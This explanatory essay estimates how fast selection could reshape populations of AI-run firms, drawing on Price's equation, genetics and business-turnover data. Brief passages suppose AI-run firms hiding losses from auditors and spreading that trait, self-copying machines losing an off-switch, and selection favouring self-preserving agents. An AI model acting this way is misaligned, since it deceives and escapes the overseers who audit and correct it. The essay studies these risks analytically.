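# How many generations of AI-run firms could pass before people respond

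## What counts as a generation of firms, and why does the number matter?

An AI-run firm is an organization, of any legal form, in which AI agents do the managing and most of the work. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Such a firm consists largely of files: the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), its instructions, its records and its code. Its owners could in principle copy those files to open similar firms, then close the ones that lose money and copy the profitable ones. Could this kind of selection shape AI-run firms within a few years, perhaps in directions nobody chose?

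How far a population of AI-run firms could change before people respond depends on how much each cycle of founding, testing, copying and closing changes it, and on how many cycles fit into that time. Biologists count such cycles in generations. Generations are harder to count for firms, because firms open and close at all times of year, last from months to centuries, and often have no parent.

### What selection needs

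In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, which Arthur (2026) discusses in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Members of a population must differ in their traits, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. Without the last condition, change cannot accumulate. Arthur notes that if long-beaked finches do better but do not reliably pass on long beaks, the population will fluctuate instead of settling on long beaks.

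Some researchers already apply these conditions to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that AI agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, that developers adapt new versions from old ones, and that accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents are more likely to replace humans and other AIs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems that replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources. Meeting the conditions does not determine how fast anything changes, so estimating the speed requires a separate quantity.

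George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, supplied one in the early 1970s. In its simple form his equation reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

- z is some measurable trait of a firm, for instance the share of its spending that goes on legal compliance. z̄ is the average of z across all firms, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next.
- w is relative fitness: the number of firms that a given firm accounts for in the next period (itself, if it survives, plus its copies), divided by the average of that number across the population.
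- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when firms with more of the trait leave more successors, and zero when the two have nothing to do with each other.

Counting survival as part of fitness follows Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, who define an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one. This suits firms because a firm that stays open another year keeps its traits in the population, just as a copy would.

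The simple form holds only where successors match their parents on average. The full form, which Gardner (2020) derives in *Price's equation made clear*, has a second term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here Δz is the difference between a firm and its successors, and E is the average over all firms. The covariance is the change due to selection, and E(wΔz) is the change due to imperfect or altered transmission. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition. It makes no predictions until someone fills in the terms.

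The terms can have opposite signs, as in a made-up population of 100 firms where half carry some trait (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). Carriers leave an average of 1.1 successors each, and the others leave 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so with perfect copying the carriers' share rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. If one in ten of the carriers' successors fails to pick up the trait, the second term becomes 0.55 × (−0.1) = −0.055, and the share falls to 49.5%, even though carriers still leave more successors than the other firms.

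The second term can also be positive. Duthie and Luque give an example of three plants whose average fruit yield rises from 1.1 kg to 1.3 kg in a year. Half of the rise comes from the best plant leaving two offspring, and the other half from better soil that helped all of them. Similarly, if every AI-run firm adopted a new model at once, the average firm would improve without any selection.

### Yudkowsky's case that corporations do not evolve

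In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human reasoning, considered how strong selection among companies is. He was answering a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics. He granted that companies compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die, but argued that the resulting pressure is far too weak to build anything complex.

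One reason is that child companies resemble their parents only weakly. Much of a company's character comes from its chief officers, who can't be in both companies when it spins off a division. If companies hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection has at most about four generations to work with, because the effects of anything earlier have faded. If each copy keeps half of what set its parent apart from the average, one sixteenth is left after four copyings. If each copy keeps 99%, half is left after 69 copyings. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so it can preserve an advantage for millions of generations.

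Another reason is that too few generations have passed. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it start to spread. He wrote that even if corporations copied themselves with digital accuracy, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA World" (a conjectured stage of life before DNA). He gave no calculation for the figure of ten, which is best read as an order of magnitude.

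He did accept that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, so the survivors are better than average. But he compared this to the night sky, where long-burning stars are over-represented because the others have gone out. Stars don't pass on their longevity, so they don't develop organs for burning longer. On this view, firms lack cumulative adaptation, which is improvement over many generations, each starting from what the earlier ones kept.

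Selection that accumulates is far faster than sifting once. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels every second would need around 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if they leave each correct letter in place.

Yudkowsky argues that the complex features of companies come from people designing them. A manager introduces an elaborate change all at once, containing perhaps a thousand bits of information, and whether the firm goes bankrupt adds a few more bits. Changes that a person or an AI makes on purpose, rather than through random copying errors, are called directed variation.

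His list of what evolution needs in order to produce complex adaptations is longer than Lewontin's:

- entities that replicate;
- substantial variation in their characteristics;
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction;
- accurate inheritance over many generations;
- frequent births, amounting to a significant fraction of the breeding population;
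- many iterations during which all of this stays true.

A reader pointed out a limit to the argument in a comment under the post. The list may be necessary for new complex structures, but selection can have drastic results without them. Suppose tiny self-copying machines have a built-in circuit that stops them at a set point, and one machine produces offspring without it. A single step of selection is enough for that line to multiply out of control. Similarly, if a few AI-run firms already cut a corner that the others don't, selection only has to multiply those firms, which takes far fewer generations than building a new type.

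Another reader, citing the economist Eric Beinhocker, proposed that competition selects business plans rather than companies. Someone replied that business models probably pass between human minds with poor accuracy. Their disagreement matters for what should count as a generation.

### Rounds, generations and cycle time

Here, a unit is anything that owners start, copy and close as a whole. It may be a team of agents, a venture inside a larger company, or a legally separate company. In one selection round, someone or the market tests the units, removes some and copies others.

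Rounds are easy to count and easy to misread. A round that replaces half the population does far more than one that replaces a hundredth. Yudkowsky deals with this by treating the number of generations as "an integral over the fraction of the population that consists of newly created individuals". In plainer terms, one adds up the newcomers as they arrive, and a generation has passed when they equal the size of the whole population. If every round replaces the same fraction, then:

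generations = number of rounds × fraction replaced per round

Population geneticists use a similar convention. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* uses the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual dies and one is born at each step, and defines a generation as N steps, where N is the population size.

If 100 of 1,000 firms close each year and 100 new ones replace them, each year adds 0.1 of a generation, so one generation takes ten years. If young and old firms are equally likely to close, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original firms are still open after those ten years, and some of the newer ones have already closed. At this rate, Yudkowsky's ten generations would take a century.

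Selection accumulates only when new firms copy successful ones. If 80 of the 100 new firms each year start from scratch, only 20 are copies, and a generation of copying takes 50 years. The firms that start from scratch also dilute what selection has achieved so far. If every firm is equally likely to close or be copied, then after ten years only 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of firms belong to the original thousand or descend from them.

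The table applies the same arithmetic to four invented rates of turnover. Its last column is the time one generation of copying takes, multiplied by Yudkowsky's figure of 768.

| Firms replaced per year, out of 1,000 | Of these, copies of existing firms | Time per generation | Time per generation of copying | Time for 768 generations of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 years | 10 years | 7,680 years |
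| 100 | 20 | 10 years | 50 years | 38,400 years |
| 500 | 400 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 1,920 years |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 1 month | 1 month | 64 years |

A 3% advantage would take decades to spread even if the whole population turned over every month. Fitting 768 generations into three years would require the whole population to turn over every 34 hours. A larger advantage would spread in fewer generations, though the number also depends on population size, and the differences between firms could be larger than 3%.

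Generations measure how much of a population has turned over, but not how soon a new unit can itself be copied. The cycle time measures this. It is the shortest time from founding a unit to founding a copy that someone chose to make because of the unit's results. It includes setting the unit up, running it long enough to learn whether it does better than others (the test time), and making the copy.

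Either measure can be shorter than the other. If a unit can go from founding to chosen copy in a day, but owners replace only 1% of units a month, a generation still takes 100 months. If an owner has one unit with a long, good record and replaces all the others with copies of it, a generation can pass in one night. But if the owner wants to choose among those copies by their own results, the next generation takes at least one cycle time.

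### Why good companies do not clone themselves

Human firms differ widely and persistently in efficiency, and the bad ones risk bankruptcy, yet the best do not copy themselves into every industry until all companies descend from one ancestor. Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that firms have variation and selection but lack replication, because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. When a large company spins off a division, the new firm may inherit nothing of what made the parent good, and a company that the parent buys keeps its old character. Many firms cannot even reproduce themselves over time, and grow sluggish as the founders' habits fade. Branwen also has the impression that the average corporation is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago, new technology aside, though he gives no data for it. Franchises are a partial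 exception, but the parent company creates the offshoots, which seldom found any of their own.

Branwen adds that if a business's only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, it gets one bit of information about billions of decisions, and nobody can tell which of them mattered. Comparing many firms over many rounds would sort good decisions from bad ones, but only slowly, at great expense, and if firms can be copied reliably enough. He expects copying to become easier as corporations turn into software, at which point they might replicate precisely and begin to evolve large gains in efficiency.

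AI-run firms would remove part of the difficulty of copying a firm, because owners can duplicate weights, instructions and records exactly. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* extends the point to whole teams and a firm's culture, though he gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. But selection depends on copying fidelity, which is how closely a new unit resembles its parent in the traits that affect success. Customers, contracts, licences and reputation are not copied with the files. A firm that prospered because it was first in its market cannot pass that advantage to a copy, which arrives later.

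Founding a firm would also become cheaper, but that raises the count of generations only while there is room for new firms. Yudkowsky imagined self-copying machines that eat the whole Earth and then go through less than one more generation before the Sun dies, because nothing clears space for new ones. Firms reach the same limit when they have used up the available customers or computing power. After that, generations pass only as fast as existing firms close.

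Exact copying also creates a problem that human firms do not have. Gardner shows that the covariance in Price's equation equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. If all units run the same model on the same instructions, the variance is close to zero, so selection is too, however fast the units multiply. Yudkowsky makes the same point about machines whose encrypted blueprints allow no inheritable errors. Lo and Zhao add that AI instances with shared weights and infrastructure can fail together, and a failure that hits every unit equally does not select among them.

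Owners who want their firms to improve will therefore have to introduce differences on purpose, or let the agents do it. As in Yudkowsky's division of labour, most of the complexity would come from design, now by AIs as well as humans, and selection would determine which designs spread. A handful of generations may be enough for that selection if the differences in success are large. Some improvement would need no generations, since a single firm can keep the changes that work and drop the rest, just as Arthur's lock reaches its phrase without having offspring.

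## How many rounds of selection does adaptation take in theory?

Selection can make an existing type of firm more common, or it can help build a trait that no firm has yet. Population geneticists have worked out the math for both.

### How long an existing type takes to spread

Suppose one type of firm out-reproduces its rivals by a fraction s per generation, so that s is 0.03 for a 3% advantage. Its odds are the number of firms of that type divided by the number of all other firms. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, so after t generations they have grown by a factor of (1 + s)ᵗ. Solving for t gives:

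generations = ln(odds at the end ÷ odds at the start) ÷ ln(1 + s)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If s is the advantage per round instead of per generation, the answer comes out in rounds.

A type that makes up 0.1% of firms has odds of 1 to 999, and those odds must rise to 1 to 1 for it to reach half the population. With a 3% advantage per generation, this takes ln(999) ÷ ln(1.03), or 6.91 ÷ 0.0296, which is about 234 generations. It takes about 72 with a 10% advantage, and about 10 if the type doubles relative to its rivals each generation. Most of the change comes late, because halfway through the type still makes up only about 3% of firms, whatever its advantage.

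| Advantage per generation | From 0.1% to 50% | From 0.1% to 99.9% | From one in 100,000 to all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 234 | 467 | 779 |
| 10% | 72 | 145 | 242 |
| 100% (doubling) | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The last column shows the source of Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations. His earlier post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), uses the formula 2 ln(N) ÷ s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. For 100,000 individuals and a 3% advantage, that is 2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03, or 768. The formula estimates how many generations a gene takes to spread from a single copy to nearly the whole population. It replaces ln(1 + s) with s, so it gives 768 instead of 779. A population of 1,000 firms would need only about 460 generations, so the times for 768 generations in the earlier table of turnover rates would shrink by 40%.

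*Natural selection and gene substitution* argues that the continuous version of the rule, dp/dt = sp(1 − p), where p is the type's share, also describes growing and shrinking populations reasonably well. This matters for AI-run firms because their numbers could rise quickly.

Firms may also have much larger advantages than genes do. Yudkowsky points out that a gene can spread only through its own success at reproducing, as if Henry Ford had to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more cars. A business with high returns can raise money from investors and expand far faster than its own profits would allow.

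### What selection costs

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one gene variant with another. He found that the number hardly depends on the strength of selection unless selection is very intense, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. He estimated that the total is often about 30 times the number of individuals in a generation. Nunney, in a paper on this cost of selection, reports Haldane's conclusion that a population is unlikely to replace more than one variant per 300 generations over the long run. At that pace, selection removes a tenth of the population each generation.

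For units that copy themselves whole, the total loss from selection is simpler to calculate. Integrating the continuous rule above gives ln(1 ÷ starting share) times the population size. For a type that starts at 0.1%, that is 6.9 times the population size, so in a population of 1,000 firms, about 6,900 have to lose out for this one reason as the type spreads.

How long a trait takes to spread depends on which firms close and which ones founders copy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms close and are replaced each year, that one firm starts with a trait that prevents closure, and that founders copy surviving firms at random, including the trait. The share of firms with the trait then grows by a ninth each year and reaches half after about 59 years. If every founder instead copies a firm with the trait, 101 firms have it after one year and 501 after five years, which is half a generation.

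Choosing which firm to copy can therefore speed up selection far more than bankruptcy can. But if existing firms don't change, a new type still cannot reach half the population until half of the firms have been replaced.

### How much information a round can add

Building something new takes longer, and geneticists measure the information it requires in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, which halves the number of possibilities. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that Haldane's cost equals the information a population gains when one variant takes over. For the type that started at 0.1%, Haldane's cost was 6.9 population sizes, and 6.9 ÷ ln 2 is 10 bits, enough to pick out one firm in a thousand.

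Suppose owners keep the best tenth of their units and copy them until they have the original number again. Each round rules out nine tenths of the possibilities, so it adds at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Keeping the best half adds at most 1 bit, and closing only the worst tenth adds at most 0.15. To match the thousand bits that Yudkowsky allowed for a manager's elaborate change, selection alone would need at least 300 rounds if owners keep the best tenth, 1,000 if they keep the best half, and about 6,600 if they close only the worst tenth.

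Several authors have proposed limits of this kind for living things:

- Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, calculated that information accumulates in proportion to the cost of selection. His standard cost of 0.199 corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals have gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.
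- Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or 1 bit for four offspring.
- Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) uses the same reasoning. If 16 children are born and two survive to breed, selection supplies 3 bits. All the traits under selection have to share those bits, so a strong advantage in one trait can drown out a weak advantage in another.

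Real adaptation is usually much slower than these limits allow. In Worden's example, a new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises the number of offspring by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps. Worden assumes ten steps of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. In each step, about one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and that group takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. All ten steps take around 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation. If each step instead doubled a firm's success relative to its rivals, the spread formula gives about 4 generations per step and 39 in all.

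These times exclude the wait for the right variant to appear, which is even longer for parts that depend on each other. In an example from *Evolutions Are Stupid*, gene B gives a 5% advantage only to carriers of gene A, who make up 1% of the population, so B's average advantage is 0.05% and B will almost certainly die out. One reader replied that blind trial and error might still be worthwhile if each test used few enough resources, which could be true of some tests on software.

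Selection can also run out of differences between firms. Suppose that each round, the best tenth of 1,000 distinct firms are kept and copied exactly to replace the rest. After one round every firm descends from one of 100 originals, after two rounds from one of 10, and after three from the same one. By then the population has gained about 10 bits, and further rounds of exact copying add nothing. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note a milder version of this in artificial breeding, where very strong selection brings faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run, because it uses up diversity.

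### Whether mixing raises the limit

The physicist David MacKay disputed that the limit applies to organisms that mix their genes. In his 1999 model, which Worden describes in detail, each individual has G genes that are either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if variety comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents mix their genes (recombination).

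With 10,000 genes set at random, the number of good genes per individual has a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 genes. Mixing then gives the survivors' offspring new combinations of genes, so they vary widely again and the next round can make a similar gain.

Worden thinks the model doesn't apply to real organisms, because it assumes that each good gene adds a separate benefit. Proteins, eyes and brains work only if many parts fit together, so he says fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He concedes that his proof isn't rigorous.

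Hledík and colleagues prove a general upper bound on how much information a population can gain per generation, which equals the variation in fitness (measured in bits) multiplied by the population size. If owners keep the best tenth of 1,000 units, the bound is 3.3 × 1,000, or 3,300 bits per round. Getting near this bound requires weak selection spread over many traits at once. When selection on a single trait is strong enough to guarantee the outcome, the gain falls to as little as one bit per bit of variation in fitness, which is why Kimura and Worden, whose models left out chance, found tighter limits.

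For AI-run firms, the answer would depend on how founders copy. If they duplicate whole firms and keep the best tenth, about 3.3 bits per round is the sensible figure. If they combine one firm's pricing software with another's customer service, they could gain more, provided the parts work well independently. Where the parts have to fit together, Worden's objection also applies to firms. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes a measure that could also cover selection among groups, though whole groups raise further difficulties.

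### What imperfect copying loses

So far the copies have been exact. When they aren't, animal and plant breeders use a formula known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above the population average. R, the response, is how far their offspring are above that same average. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that they pass on. Copying fidelity plays the same role for firms.

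The equation follows from the Price equation, including its transmission term, which Harris (2026) derives for a population with mutation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. The selection term is S, the parents' lead over the average. If each copy keeps only the fraction h² of its parent's lead, the transmission term subtracts (1 − h²)S, leaving h²S. If the chosen firms have profit margins 10 points above the average and copies keep 80% of that lead, the average margin rises 8 points in the next generation. If copies keep 30%, it rises 3 points. Part of any firm's lead is luck, which copies don't inherit.

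Whether a gain lasts depends on what the copies slip back towards. If they slip towards the current average, earlier gains last, because the average already includes them. If they slip towards a fixed default, such as what the AI model does without special instructions, old gains shrink with every copying. At 80% retention, a gain of 10 points falls to 8 after one copying, 3.3 after five and 1.1 after ten. If every generation adds 10 points, the total is 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which never exceeds 50. However long selection continues, the chosen firms stand at most five generations' worth of gains above the default. At 75% retention the limit is the four generations that Yudkowsky mentioned, and at 99% it is a hundred.

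A trait that firms either have or lack spreads only if its advantage outweighs the rate at which copies lose it. If each copy has a one-in-five chance of losing the trait permanently, a 10% advantage isn't enough, because 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.88 and the trait becomes rarer. A trait whose carriers double each generation relative to their rivals still spreads, since 2 × 0.8 is 1.6. It takes about 17 generations to go from 0.1% to half the population, compared with 10 if no copies lost it, and it levels off at 60%.

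Errors also limit how much a population can retain. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins asks how much information a breeder could store in flies' genes by choosing which ones breed. If offspring don't mix genes from different parents, each element of the genome has a chance u of being miscopied, and half the population breeds, selection can keep about 0.69 ÷ u elements intact. With an error rate of 1%, that is 69 elements. Beyond that limit, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, which Manfred Eigen called an error catastrophe. With mixing, the limit grows as 1/u², which is far higher when errors are rare.

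In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit*, Yudkowsky calculated that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes, but his simulation, which included mixing, did not match the result. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and also found a limit that grows as 1/u². Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

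Computers copy files with almost no errors, so AI-run firms are unlikely to run into this limit through copying alone. Agents that redesign the new firms they start would be a greater source of loss. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. The successors may have little in common with their parents, and average success need not rise. In his simplest counterexample, each program designs only one successor, which is worse than itself.

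Success rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants stay just like it. An owner could come close to meeting the second condition by always keeping some unchanged copies of the best firms alongside the redesigned ones. The AIs in the model do not communicate or adjust their designs to what others do.

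Imperfect copying can also change which firms win. Harris describes the "survival of the flattest", in which a design that does moderately well in many variations beats an excellent one that loses most of its offspring to small copying errors. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Where copying is sloppy, a firm that tolerates errors could displace a more profitable but more fragile one.

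### Chance in small populations

The spread formula assumes that a type survives its early generations, but a new type usually starts with one or a few firms, which may close for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Evolutions Are Stupid* gives the chance that a single new copy takes over as about 2s, where s is the copy's advantage. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance, and would need to appear about 17 times, on average, to succeed once. If 100 firms already have a trait with the same advantage, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 0.2%.

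As a reader explained under a 2011 repost, *Seq Rerun: Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways*, the rule holds only for small advantages in very large populations. For N units with one copy of each trait, the fuller formula is:

chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The version of the formula for animals has 4N in place of 2N because animals carry two copies of each gene. Among 1,000 firms, a single firm with a 3% advantage has a 5.8% chance of taking over, compared with 0.1% for a firm with no advantage. Among 20 firms, the chances are 8.3% and 5%, so a firm's takeover is only weak evidence that its type was better.

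As a rule of thumb, selection begins to outweigh chance when N × s, the number of firms times the selective advantage, is around 1. In the single-gene model of Hledík and colleagues, the information that selection maintains rises fastest near that point. A type with a 3% advantage reaches it at about 33 firms, while a type that doubles relative to its rivals needs only a few. If the number of successors varies at random around an average of two, such a type has roughly an 80% chance of surviving when it starts from a single firm.

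Small populations also produce fewer new variants. Nunney recommends linking small populations of a species to help it survive in a changing environment, because one large population can adapt where its isolated parts could not. Similarly, an owner who compares 20 firms only with each other has less to choose from than a market that selects among thousands.

### When one step of selection is enough

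The machine that loses its off-switch, an example from a reader's comment under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, shows that a great deal can change without any of this buildup. The same reader also cites the economist Robin Hanson's example of colonizers who burn through shared resources as they spread through space. They might gain little complexity by evolving, but a type that was very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier.

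Selection needs about ten bits to make a type of firm common if it starts at one firm in a thousand, however complicated the type is. Even if an AI or a person designed a thousand-bit way of hiding losses from auditors, selection would need only ten bits to make it the norm. If owners keep the best tenth of firms in each round, and the firms that hide losses are always among them, three rounds are enough.

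## How quickly do human firms replace one another?

Three rounds that each replace nine tenths of the firms add up to 2.7 generations. Human firms would take roughly 20 to 40 years to turn over that many times, depending on which firms one counts.

### Companies on the stock market

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. It counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales in the study's database, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them.

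A company's chance of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same however old it was. Companies can therefore be described by a half-life, the time it takes for half of any starting group to disappear. Estimates ranged from 7.0 to 11.9 years. The lowest estimate leaves out companies that outlived the study, which biases it towards early deaths, while the methods that include them gave 10.5 to 11.9 years. The researchers consider about ten years typical, whatever the industry.

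A half-life converts into generations as follows:

- The yearly death rate is ln(2) ÷ 10, or about 6.9%.
- The average life is 1 ÷ 0.069, or 14.4 years. It exceeds the half-life because a few companies last very long.
- If a newcomer replaces every company that disappears, five years bring 5 × 0.069, or 0.35 of a generation.

The full range of estimates gives between 0.29 and 0.49 of a generation in five years.

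Few of these deaths were failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1%, and an acquired company's habits may survive inside its buyer. Another 15.2% of the companies left the stock exchange, and only 8% of the deaths were bankruptcies or liquidations. If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as removal by the market, one generation takes about 180 years. If the 28% of deaths with the cause "other" also count, it takes 40 years.

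Turnover may have sped up. Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) estimated that the life span of listed US companies had nearly halved in three decades. According to The Fiscal Times' *U.S. Companies Are Dying Faster Than Ever* (2015), the group's consultants put a company's chance of disappearing within five years at about one in three, up from one in 20 half a century earlier, which would be a rise from 0.05 to 0.41 generations per five years. They attributed the change to a wave of smaller, younger companies that went public between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s.

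But they drew partly on the same database as Daepp and colleagues, who warn that it records almost no deaths in its first 20 years because the early data has gaps. Those gaps probably explain some of the apparent rise. Start-ups do not show the same trend. *On the Mortality of Companies* finds that businesses started from 1947 to 1954 died off faster than those founded since 1994.

### All employers

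Most businesses never reach the stock market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers 9.5 million private establishments in the United States. An establishment is usually a single place of business, such as a shop or factory, while a firm is a legal business that may own many establishments. If a chain closes ten shops but stays in business, that counts as ten establishment deaths and no firm deaths.

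About 1.3 million establishments opened in the year to March 2026, not counting seasonal reopenings. The quarterly opening rates for that year add up to 13.8% of all establishments. Closures ran at 12.9% in the year to June 2025, the latest figure available because the bureau waits three quarters to confirm that a closure is permanent. At 13.8% a year, a generation takes about seven years, so 0.69 of a generation passes in five years.

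Economic shocks have not changed this pace much. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy, 4.0% of establishments closed for good, compared with 2.9% the quarter before. The highest opening rate in any calendar year since 2016 was 16.2%, in 2021. Five years at that rate would amount to only 0.81 of a generation.

The Census Bureau, which counts businesses once a year, gets lower figures than the labor bureau. Its data for early 2020 show an entry rate of 9.3% for establishments (Goetz), while the labor bureau's quarterly rates for the year to March 2020 add up to 12.6%. Part of the gap probably comes from businesses that open and close between two annual counts. *Characteristics of Survival* (Knaup) reports that 13% of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 were gone within six months. Statistics Canada (2026) likewise publishes both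 monthly openings and closures and annual entrants and exits, and defines them differently.

Whole firms turn over more slowly than the labor bureau's establishments. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, report that new firms made up 8.9% of all firms in 2021, a rate of 0.45 generations in five years. Nearly all new firms replace firms that exit. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023, only 50,000 more than the year before.

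All these counts leave out businesses without employees, which make up 82.3% of the 36.2 million small businesses in the United States, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). They would also leave out an AI-run firm with no employees.

### Why small and young businesses turn over faster

In Goetz's figures, firms with a single location have an entry rate of 11.0%. Subtracting these firms from the total leaves a rate of about 5% for the branches of larger firms. Unlike an independent shop, a branch can draw on its parent's money and reputation when business is bad. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that started larger lived longer. They describe the usual explanation, the "liability of newness": new firms need time to build skills and relationships, and they tend to be small, so a shock hits them harder.

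US businesses are most likely to close in their first years. Of the establishments that opened in March 1994, 79.6% were still open a year later and 18.0% after 23 years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, 2018). Of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, 51.6% lasted five years (Axios, 2025). *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports from federal data that about a third of businesses last ten years, a fifth last 20 and 13% last 30. These figures imply that about 13% of the remaining businesses close each year during the first five years, but only about 4% a year during the third decade.

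Listed companies do not go through this dangerous period, perhaps because they have already survived it before listing. Daepp and colleagues found that slightly fewer disappeared in their first few years than expected at a constant rate, and suggested that the money raised by selling shares protects them for a while.

New businesses are also small. In the first quarter of 2026, the average new establishment had about three workers, compared with about 14 for all establishments. According to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, establishments less than a year old made up 11% of the national total in March 2025 but employed 3% of workers, while those that opened before March 1993 made up 14% and employed 38%. Counted by workers instead of establishments, newcomers replace only about 2.9% of the economy per year, so a generation takes about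 34 years.

That measure ignores the growth of existing businesses, which also affects selection because a successful firm can spread its methods by hiring instead of founding copies. Jobs added at new and growing establishments came to 22.9% of employment in the year to March 2026. At that rate, 1.1 generations of jobs would pass in five years. The true figure is lower, because the same firm may add jobs in one quarter and cut them in the next.

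### How old is a firm when someone copies it?

Turnover rates do not measure how old a firm is when founders copy it, and neither do official statistics on firm births, because they do not identify a new firm's parent. A simple model gives a rough estimate. If the number of listed companies is stable, they die at the constant rate above, and founders copy existing companies at random, then the average age of a parent equals the average age of existing companies, which is 14.4 years. If founders copy only companies with at least five years of results, it rises to 19.4 years. Both figures count from a company's first reported sales in the database, so its age since founding would be higher.

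Real spin-offs can come much sooner. Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory opened in California in 1956, and the next year eight of its employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of those eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. The parent firms were about one and eleven years old at the time of the spin-offs. This is a famous success story, so it is weak evidence of the typical interval. The eight left because they disliked how William Shockley ran his laboratory. They took its technical knowledge but rejected its management, so a quick spin-off need not copy a successful firm.

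Yudkowsky guessed that corporations are at most ten generations into their evolution. Britain first let companies incorporate by simple registration in 1844. At today's average of 14.4 years per generation, the 182 years since then make about 13 generations, which is close to his figure. But that assumes every new company copies an old one. If only one in five does, fewer than three generations of copying have passed.

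### The fastest human cases

In leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, 65% of new establishments last two years and 44% last four, only slightly below average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005). Turnover is faster in construction, where 24% of the establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 had closed a year later, compared with 12.5% in agriculture, according to the Bureau. If establishments always closed at the rate of first-year construction businesses and each was replaced immediately, the population would pass through 1.4 generations in five years.

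Generations can pass faster in a growing franchise chain, because it deliberately copies a tested format. Suppose a chain expands from 10 outlets to 100 in five years and closes none. Counting each new outlet as a fraction of those open at the time gives ln(100 ÷ 10), or 2.3 generations. Once the chain has filled its market, it needs new outlets only to replace those that close. At the 5% a year estimated above for branches of larger firms, only 0.25 of a generation passes in five years. A chain can also grow quickly without selecting among its outlets, since the head office creates them.

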